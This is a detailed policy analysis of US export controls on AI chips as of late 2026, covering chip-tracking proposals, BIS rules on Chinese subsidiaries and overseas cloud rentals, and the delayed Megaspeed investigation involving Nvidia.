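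An auditor can check shipping records at little expense by picking a random sample of chips and comparing the export license, the purchase order, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. Chips become harder to trace after the first sale, because Nvidia's chips pass through server makers and a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world. A foreign reseller must obey the EAR, but inspecting its records may require its government's help. Avellar and Grunewald expect paperwork checks to catch only smugglers of low or moderate skill.

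BIS could not do all this work itself. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would not be enough. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, though no system for doing so exists yet. The Senate has also passed a bill to create a program for insiders to report smuggling, possibly for a reward (Fang, 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*).

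### Finding out who is renting a chip

Even a perfect location check would not detect a company in Beijing renting a chip in Kuala Lumpur if the chip never moved. The November 2026 rule subjects such rentals to licensing above a certain size, so BIS now needs to know who is using a chip as well as where it is.

Cloud companies already hold some information about how their chips are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates their billing records, which include the type of chip and the hours of use, as ready for monitoring today. Software that looks at power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has tested it systematically against customers trying to disguise their work. Identity checks on customers need more engineering and coordination, because a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others. None of these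 methods covers companies that run chips in their own buildings.

Meters inside a chip could count its operations, but they are much further off. They would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, and they still wouldn't identify the customer.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the industry's objections

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group used to argue that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track where chips are for US government audits.

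Three days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he called for industry and government to work together, and listed a new chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls among Nvidia's own changes. He did not endorse the Chip Security Act there. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, he had conceded under oath two days earlier that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

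Fleet Intelligence has badly weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. This could also matter legally, because the June text requires only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Fleet Intelligence has done less to weaken the claim that tracking is untested, because software that works for customers who want to keep Nvidia as a supplier may not work against a buyer who is trying to defeat it.

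Another objection is that tracking could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, written about an earlier Senate version, warns that hackers could use a flaw in the tracking mechanism to locate chips in sensitive American systems or disable them. The June text partly addresses this concern, because it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or physical changes to the chip, and it exempts chips inside the United States. But if a company ships the same tracking software everywhere, a flaw in it could affect American customers too.

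Foreign buyers may also be reluctant to buy chips that an American agency can locate, especially if they fear that tracking will later lead to remote control. Supporters reply that tracking could get those buyers more chips. The original bill, *Chip Security Act* (Office of Representative Bill Huizenga, 2025), predicted that better detection would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. The June text only asks Commerce for any recommendations on loosening the rules, so buyers would accept tracking first and might not get more chips in return. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they overburden American companies and untracked foreign chips are widely available.

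No one knows how many sales would be lost because of tracking. The number depends heavily on the method, because a timing check reveals roughly where a chip is, whereas an inspection puts an American official or auditor inside a customer's building. If timing checks work as well as Avellar and Grunewald expect, they would be the cheaper way to find out which buildings to inspect.

### Whether tracking would make enforcement less selective

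Whether BIS pursues a smuggler now depends partly on luck, such as a tip from a competitor or a reporter's interest in one company. If every exported chip had a location-verification mechanism, a missed check would produce the same alert for a large Nvidia customer as for a small reseller. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence cannot do this alone, because it covers only Nvidia's chips and some of its customers, and Nvidia earns money from the companies it is checking. A legal mandate would also cover AMD and other American chip designers.

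The June version would allow a good deal of unequal treatment, because Commerce could set different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Stricter checks in a country with a lot of smuggling would be easy to defend in public. It would be harder to defend letting American cloud companies vouch for their own chips while their foreign competitors had to accept inspections, unless Commerce could show that the American companies were less likely to divert chips.

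Universal tracking would probably make detection more even, but prosecutors and BIS would still choose which alerts to pursue. Mandatory reporting would at least leave a record of the alerts they ignored, which Congress or the department's inspector general could compare with the cases they brought. The change from "includes" to "may include" in the reporting clause is therefore one of the more damaging edits to the bill.

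## The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, and its replacement

Knowing where chips are helps BIS only if sellers and officials agree on which sales need a license. For a year, they disagreed about whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license. The disagreement began in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule but left the rule's text in the regulations.

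### A rule that stayed on the books

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for favored buyers. The rule sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy with few limits, countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and most others faced caps on how much computing power they could import. The rule also restricted exports of some advanced AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while ensuring access for countries and companies that accepted its security conditions.

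Small orders did not need a license. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 H100s.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. According to Crowell & Moring (2025), the agency said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations. Chip companies and allied governments had also protested. BIS promised one regulation to formalize the rescission and another to replace the rule, and took 18 months to publish either.

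In the meantime, exporters had a press release that contradicted the published regulations. BIS had not formally rescinded the rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) later pointed out, but within a week of the announcement Crowell & Moring told clients that BIS had "formally rescinded" it.

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected little practical effect, because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. That does not settle whether a court could.

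### Whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad still needed a license

The headquarters test for buyers with a Chinese parent had been in force since November 2023. The Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips into a different section of the EAR, where it became part of the new worldwide license requirement. The test for weaker controlled chips stayed where it was.

Suppose that in late 2025 the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company ordered Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The seller needed a license if BIS had stopped enforcing only what the Diffusion Rule added, but not if BIS had stopped enforcing everything in the new section.

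BIS settled on the narrower reading in guidance it posted on May 31, 2026. It said that the headquarters test had applied since 2023 and that the non-enforcement policy had never covered sales to companies with Chinese parents.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, read the previous year differently. He called the gap "a HUGE problem" and said it had allowed overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies to buy Blackwell chips without a license, according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. The Edge Singapore reported that at least some Trump officials also believed BIS's May 2025 decisions had made such shipments legal until the Sunday notice.

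BIS has the better argument about the text. The broader reading would have required a license to send the Malaysian subsidiary a weaker chip but not a stronger one, which nobody could have intended. A press release also cannot repeal a regulation. But McGuire's complaint was about what BIS had led people to think it would enforce, and the argument about the text does not answer that. If officials in the same administration thought the sales were legal, a reseller in Singapore could easily have thought so too.

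In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argued that the guidance suggested American firms had sold chips to Chinese firms illicitly, and called for Congress to investigate. Part of his evidence was that BIS let data center operators keep using chips they already had. That is weak evidence of illegal sales, because BIS may only have wanted to avoid shutting down data centers while it found out what had happened. Burnham also traced the headquarters test to the Diffusion Rule, although the test is more than a year older than the rule.

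FDD and McGuire cannot both be right about the law. Either the sales were legal and BIS itself created the gap, or they were illegal and BIS took a year to correct a misunderstanding that its own announcement had caused.

Nobody has established how many chips went through the gap. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites an anonymous source in the chip supply chain, who gave Reuters an estimate of hundreds of thousands. The Edge Singapore reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. If Nvidia complied, most of any such sales must have come from server makers and resellers, and one anonymous estimate is not enough to show that they sold that many chips.

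McGuire also pointed to a gap in the guidance. Foundries such as TSMC had been required to check that the advanced chips they made were not for Chinese shell companies, but BIS didn't say whether it was enforcing that requirement. BIS tightened the checks on foundries in November.

### Companies that tried to comply

The guidance meant that honest exporters might have broken the law without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig advised them to review recent sales and distributor relationships, identify every customer with a Chinese parent, and consider a voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation in the hope of a lighter penalty.

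Data center operators could not be sure that they had permission to keep using and servicing their chips, or how long that permission would last. BIS said that "bona fide operators" could do so "until further notice", but Rosenbaum and Levitt note that it did not define "bona fide operators" or say when more guidance would come.

The letter to Nvidia made the treatment of sellers less equal. The largest chip company knew how BIS read the rule, while a small reseller had to work it out from a press release. A cautious reseller who applied for a license could lose the order to a competitor who did not apply. There is no sign that BIS meant to favor Nvidia, but it could have avoided the problem by publishing the same answer a year earlier. BIS failed Lon Fuller's standard that rules should be public and clear, even if no Chinese subsidiary bought any chips.

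### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

A Chinese company could rent restricted chips that it couldn't buy. The 2023 rule forbade unlicensed exports of chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, but according to National Law Review, it did not expressly mention selling that entity computing power as a service, and under BIS's advice such services fell outside the EAR. A data center company in Malaysia could therefore lawfully import Nvidia chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing while keeping the chips in Malaysia.

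Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly in lists of the world's ten largest importers of AI chips as BIS tightened the controls on China. Investors have put nearly $100 billion into Malaysian data centers since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Malaysian government approved another RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports.

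These figures show that the region has a lot of capacity to rent, but not who uses it. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that the largest operators there were mostly Western companies that used the capacity mainly for themselves. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China when it answered a newspaper's questions in November. Some operators may not know who uses their capacity either, because in a colocation center the operator supplies the building, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers and may rent the computing power to someone else.

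ChinaTalk's estimate, still the best available, is that Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about 1,026,000 H100 chips by renting abroad. If this is right, renting was their largest source of computing power, ahead of smuggled chips, domestic chips and lawful imports, and stopping all chip smuggling would not have reduced it.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The replacement rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed that it be issued, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government.

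A seller now needs a license to supply advanced chips to any foreign data center that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. National Law Review converted this threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
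| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 chip (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold of 758 H100s is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy each year without a license, and it is far too low for training a leading model. Under the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations requires about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. With 758 H100s, it would take more than ten years.

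A company might try to get around the limit by renting 700 H100s in each of 50 places. To train one model on all of them, it would have to connect the sites, and BIS counts "linked data centers" as one if they share work over a physical or digital network. Running a finished model is easier to split across unconnected sites, because each site can serve different users. The linking provision therefore probably does more to stop large training runs than to stop Chinese companies from running models abroad.

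Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the BIS rule does not settle whether operators must add together the access of separate restricted customers. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data center, their total is above the threshold, but no single company comes close to it.

The license requirement also applies after delivery. If a data center imports chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a license even though the chips haven't moved.

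Sellers must find out how a data center screens its customers and whether Chinese owners control any of them. The checks can extend to a customer's own customers. If a Singaporean company rents chips in Malaysia and uses them to train a model for a company in Shanghai, the Malaysian data center is indirectly serving the Shanghai company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some operators will have to renegotiate their contracts to get this information.

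BIS exempted computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and posts on shopping and social media sites. The exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images or software. It will be hard to police, since the same chips can run both kinds of system and a seller or operator has to report only the arrangement's purpose.

Data centers that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, and applying by then is not enough. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it may be reasonable to expect anything above 12 million TPP to count. Operators who miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale could not tell from the rule which prohibition they would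 be breaking.

The number of licenses BIS grants will mainly determine how much access the rule removes. BIS says it will review applications for data centers case by case. If it refused them all and operators obeyed, the rule could remove more computing power than ending smuggling would. But the rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because they haven't been exported. A Chinese company could therefore move some of its rentals to an American data center, which American officials could at least inspect.

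### Rentals that BIS now says were illegal

In the introduction to the rule, BIS also said that the 2023 headquarters test had always covered chips exported for a data center whose "exclusive or primary" remote user was a Chinese company, meaning one that used more than half of the computing power. It told companies that had violated this requirement to disclose the violations.

If a Malaysian data center imported 2,000 H100s in 2024 and was built to rent 1,200 of them to one Chinese company, BIS now says the exporter needed a license at the time. If the plan was to rent that company only 900, the exporter did not need a license under the 2023 test but would need one under the new rule, because 900 exceeds its threshold of 758.

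BIS's reading can be defended because its earlier advice was about providing computing power as a service, whereas the 2023 test is about shipping chips. A shipment to a building that mostly serves one Chinese company is arguably "for" that company. However, companies could not have known about a 50% limit that BIS first explained in 2026. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review mocks them as a retroactive ban.

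Punishing companies that followed BIS's published advice would violate the justified expectations that Fuller wanted governments to respect. The disclosure request already puts these companies in a difficult position, because one that reports an old rental may be admitting to conduct that was lawful at the time.

### The five countries and the exemption for American companies

The rule added a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS said these countries posed a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement does not apply if the final recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports on the parties, the chips and their destinations.

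The data center control has no such exemption, so American companies with many Chinese customers still need a license. The table shows how the two requirements combine for a data center buying new chips.

| Data center | License because of the country? | License because of the customers? |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned, in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | No, but monthly reports | No |
| American-owned, in Malaysia, 1,000 H100s rented to Chinese companies | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
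| Japanese-owned, in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | Yes | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan, 1,000 H100s rented to Chinese companies | No | Yes |

The American and Japanese companies without Chinese customers are doing the same thing in the same country, but only the Japanese one needs a license. BIS could defend this by saying that American prosecutors can more easily reach a parent company in the United States. That difference is real, but it is a weak reason to treat the two companies differently, because a large Japanese company with American assets is also easy to reach and Japan has its own export controls. BIS could instead have exempted any company that files the reports and accepts audits. As written, the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over their competitors that the risk of diversion only partly explains.

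The choice of countries is easier to defend for Southeast Asia than for Brazil. Prosecutors or reporters have linked Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore to alleged smuggling routes, but none of the prosecutions described earlier involved Brazil. Servers in the Super Micro case also passed through Taiwan, which is not on the list. Taiwan has since prosecuted smugglers, which might explain why BIS left it off, but Singapore is on the list even though it is also investigating alleged chip diversion.

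BIS also reviews license applications for these countries less favorably than for some others. According to a separate National Law Review (2026) article, the agency will consider each application case by case, weighing how well the country's own export controls work and how much it cooperates on enforcement. For the United Arab Emirates (UAE), BIS exempts deals among preapproved companies and presumes that it will approve the rest. A July 2026 rule had promised the UAE "enhanced favorable treatment". To show that it was treating like cases alike, BIS would have to explain why a shipment to Singapore is more likely to end up in China than one to the UAE.

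Malaysia has publicly responded by complying and asking questions. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that anyone who wanted American chips had to follow American rules, and promised to inform all 117 approved data center projects once Washington explained the requirements. He also said he had seen no documents showing that tenants of Malaysian data centers had re-exported chips. He thought the United States, as the producer, should check buyers too and tell Malaysia which companies planned to import chips.

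CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the rule could reduce Malaysia's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. For that case, it assumed six months of disruption to data centers and a delay to a quarter of current construction. A loss this small makes open resistance unlikely, especially as BIS threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

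Compliance still depends on information that Malaysia is only starting to collect. The government plans to require data centers to disclose their electricity use and how many chips they import, but does not expect to introduce the bill until 2027. Operators may therefore have to prove who their customers are by February 17, before the government has a system for checking.

### The Affiliates Rule

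BIS set aside another rule, the Affiliates Rule, more openly. In September 2025, this rule extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. BIS adds the stakes together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30% by one listed organization and 20% by another, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. The rule depends on ownership rather than control, so it does not apply if a listed company appoints most of another company's board but owns only 40% of it.

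The rule was in force for about six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, the United States suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025. In return, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025). The American suspension covered listed organizations from every country, not only China.

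The one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end in November 2026, but the United States and China agreed in September to extend their trade truce, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the rule suspended through January 10, 2027. China extended the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organizations by the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the bureau gave no substantive reason for the extension and had not yet considered the public's comments on the rule.

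People who hold the discretion view can defend the suspension of the Affiliates Rule much more easily than the treatment of the Diffusion Rule, since the United States got something in return. BIS also suspended the Affiliates Rule by publishing a regulation with an end date, so exporters knew which text applied and for how long. Exporters still have to prepare for the rule's return, which may depend on the next round of trade talks, and Crowell & Moring advises them to update their screening now.

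The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already covers any buyer whose ultimate parent is in China. It leaves a wider gap for items such as chipmaking tools and design software. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) advised companies that sell these to track who owns their customers, particularly in China and Southeast Asia, where companies often hold shares in one another.

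## Megaspeed: a slow investigation of a large Nvidia customer

Without the Affiliates Rule, BIS decides separately whether to put each company on the Entity List, so it can restrict one firm and leave a similar one alone. In 2024, BIS began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, but it did not list the company until November 2026. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced how the Commerce Department handled the case, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

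Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and put its chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centers, apparently for customers in China to use remotely. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* describes internal documents that Reuters obtained, covering contracts from 2024 and 2025. The contracts include a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems involving Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Reuters found no evidence in the documents that hardware reached China. Renting chips abroad to Chinese companies was mostly lawful before the November 2026 rule, so serving these customers is not in itself evidence of smuggling.

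### From the first inquiry to the Entity List

The Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of the investigation in a joint statement with Commerce. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* had made the investigation public a year earlier. The table combines the two accounts with the later listing.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | Joint statement |
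| September 2024 | A BIS official visits Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia | New York Times, unnamed sources |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers visit Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Joint statement |
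| After the June visit | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List | BIS rule |

According to Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of the newspaper's reporting, officials were worried in September 2024 because Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. They feared that Megaspeed would ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

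Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, told senators that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. "We got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped sales to Megaspeed.

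That decision may not have cut off the supply. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given it permission. If both accounts are right, Commerce allowed shipments to a subsidiary of a company the government was investigating for chip diversion. Neither department addressed those shipments in the joint statement.

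Bain Capital's data centre unit, one of Megaspeed's landlords, acted sooner than BIS. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that the unit told its lenders in February 2026 that another customer had taken over all 68.4 megawatts set aside for Megaspeed.

### The missing 50,000 chips

Bloomberg's reporting gave the public its main reason to suspect diversion. According to Crypto News Navigator, customs records show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion. Bloomberg found only about 86,000 catalogued in Megaspeed's data centers, a difference of at least 50,000 chips, or more than a third of the total.

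A customs record shows that a chip entered a country, but not that anyone installed it. Some of the missing chips may have been in storage, or in buildings that the catalogue left out. At the earlier estimate of 1.3 kilowatts per chip, running 50,000 chips would take about 65 megawatts, which would have required at least one more large data center. Chips still in boxes would have used no power, and an inspector could have counted them.

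Other details make diversion more plausible. In a 2024 investor presentation, Megaspeed described a large cluster of Nvidia chips in an unnamed "specific area". A Chinese company using the same branding posted job ads near a Shanghai site for work on restricted Nvidia chips. In November 2026 Bloomberg used loan documents filed by two Chinese firms to trace two Blackwell systems to a Shanghai data center project linked to Alice Huang. But Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had sent hardware there, and it was unclear whether the United States had authorized the shipments.

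Nvidia spot-checked Megaspeed's sites several times in 2025 and said it had found no evidence of diversion. Jensen Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that the company still had no proof but was investigating. Malaysia's trade ministry had also seen no clear evidence of a violation, according to MEXC. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, including American export controls, and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

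The gap gave BIS good reason to demand a full count, but it does not show that Megaspeed smuggled 50,000 chips, or even that it smuggled any. Prosecutors had not announced charges against the company by early December 2026.

### Reasons to suspect favor

The most direct allegation concerns Nvidia's contacts with the investigators. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that Commerce's investigators declined to meet Nvidia in August 2025. Teter contacted them anyway and said Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had led him to believe they would talk. The Justice Department later asked the investigators to pause their work. Commerce says they followed procedure.

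Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December hearing that the department had "reportedly muzzled investigators". One ordinary explanation for the pause is that prosecutors who take over a case often want other agencies to stop approaching witnesses. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) says Justice had asked Commerce for the case. Kessler's alleged role is harder to explain that way, though encouraging a meeting is different from stopping an investigation.

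Jensen Huang also had unusual access to the White House. He confirmed donating $25 million toward President Trump's new ballroom and attending a $1 million dinner at Trump's Florida estate. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Warren also cited a $1 million gift to Trump's inauguration and alleged that Trump and the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick own Nvidia stock. These payments and alleged holdings give officials a possible motive for leniency, but nobody has produced evidence that any official delayed the Megaspeed case because of them.

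Jensen Huang had an affair with Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed until August 2025. The affair bears on enforcement because BIS relied partly on Nvidia to watch Nvidia's customers. Jensen Huang admitted he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about it. He denies giving her confidential information and says he did not believe she was a spy. Some American officials suspect she worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The relationship could have made Nvidia less careful, but Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed it.

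Trump's own intervention looks worse. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and the board reinstated him on November 23, the day BIS listed Megaspeed. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the board acted after getting Trump's backing and assurances from senior officials that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Trump has acknowledged that he backed Huang partly because the stock market was falling. He also assured the board that Huang had broken no national security laws, while the Justice Department was still investigating one of Nvidia's largest customers. A prosecutor might reasonably feel pressured by that assurance, even if Trump never mentioned Megaspeed.

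Lutnick faces a separate allegation. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays a New York Times report about a planned Malaysian data center that would supply computing power to a Chinese technology company. The data center's operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick once led and his sons now run. The allegation concerns the rules on rented computing power, so it does little to explain why BIS took so long to list Megaspeed.

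### Testing the charge

A slow investigation is not necessarily a selective one. Three questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did BIS treat similar companies faster or more harshly?
2. Did officials record reasons that they could defend in public?
3. Could the evidence have supported earlier action?

Some companies fared worse than Megaspeed. BIS added six subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese server maker, to its Entity List in March 2025, according to Asia Times. In the Super Micro case, BIS asked for a halt to shipments to the suspected front company seven months before prosecutors charged anyone.

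But BIS added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing. The suspected front company in the Super Micro case was not among the November additions, and in March 2025 BIS had left out Aivres, a server supplier partly owned by Inspur. A general halt explains much of Megaspeed's wait better than a special favor does, but it cannot explain the four months after the June 2025 visit, when BIS was still adding companies.

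Critics also say the eventual listing was unusually mild. It lacks a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. BIS had applied that designation to Chinese companies over similar concerns. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized BIS over sales to Chinese subsidiaries, thinks the listing has almost no effect without it, because TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues more convincingly that the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips already covers those chips. The omission matters mainly for weaker hardware.

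A fair comparison would need the dates when BIS first suspected, visited and restricted every cloud company in a similar position, including those that bought little from Nvidia. Most of those dates are secret, and the public cases are too few and too different to show whether BIS acted more slowly on Nvidia's large customers than on others.

Officials have given little public explanation of their reasons. BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The departments have not explained why BIS did not act on that risk earlier. Their joint statement, issued six days before the listing, did not mention the Entity List, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

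Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce, which he said "has the pen." According to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026), he said Treasury, State, War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months.

Commerce chairs the committee that decides, but formally has no veto, because the committee adds companies by majority vote, according to a 2024 BIS notice. Its members are Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. If Treasury took part, State, Defense and Treasury had three of the five votes, enough to list Megaspeed over Commerce's objection. Without Treasury, State and Defense would have needed Energy's support. Either the committee never voted, or the vote did not match the support that Bessent described, and the committee's records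 should show which.

BIS probably had enough evidence to list Megaspeed by the summer of 2025. It needed only to find a risk, not prove a crime, and even in November 2026 it cited no proven diversion. By the end of June 2025, its officials had seen the unopened boxes and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

Prosecutors can have good reasons to delay a listing, such as keeping a suspect unaware of an investigation. That reason was weak after agents had interviewed the chief executive, and weaker still after the New York Times published its story in October 2025. Investigators might also have let shipments continue to trace them, which would fit Nvidia's claim that Commerce had permitted the sales. No official has said this happened. Two people familiar with the case told reporters that Washington gave Singapore limited help in tracing server shipments, which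 counts against this explanation.

The public record therefore supports a charge of unexplained delay, but not yet a finding of selective enforcement. That finding would require evidence that officials held back because of Nvidia's connections, or that they were regularly slower with its customers than with comparable companies.

### What Congress has found out

Members of Congress had been asking for action for over a year. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, raised Megaspeed with Lutnick in October 2025 (Cotton (2025)). In March 2026, after the Super Micro charges, senators wrote to Lutnick asking him to pause licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia (Senate Banking Committee (2026)). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, complained about the delay on November 15, eight days before the listing.

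Lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang in private on December 1 and Teter on December 2, and the Senate Banking Committee held its public hearing with Huang on December 3. The testimony gave the public an explanation for the no-sell decision that the two departments had left out. Lawmakers also said that Huang had described Teter as in charge of Nvidia's compliance, while Teter told them that he was not. Huang said in his written statement that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, but his belief is weaker evidence if neither he nor Teter was watching closely.

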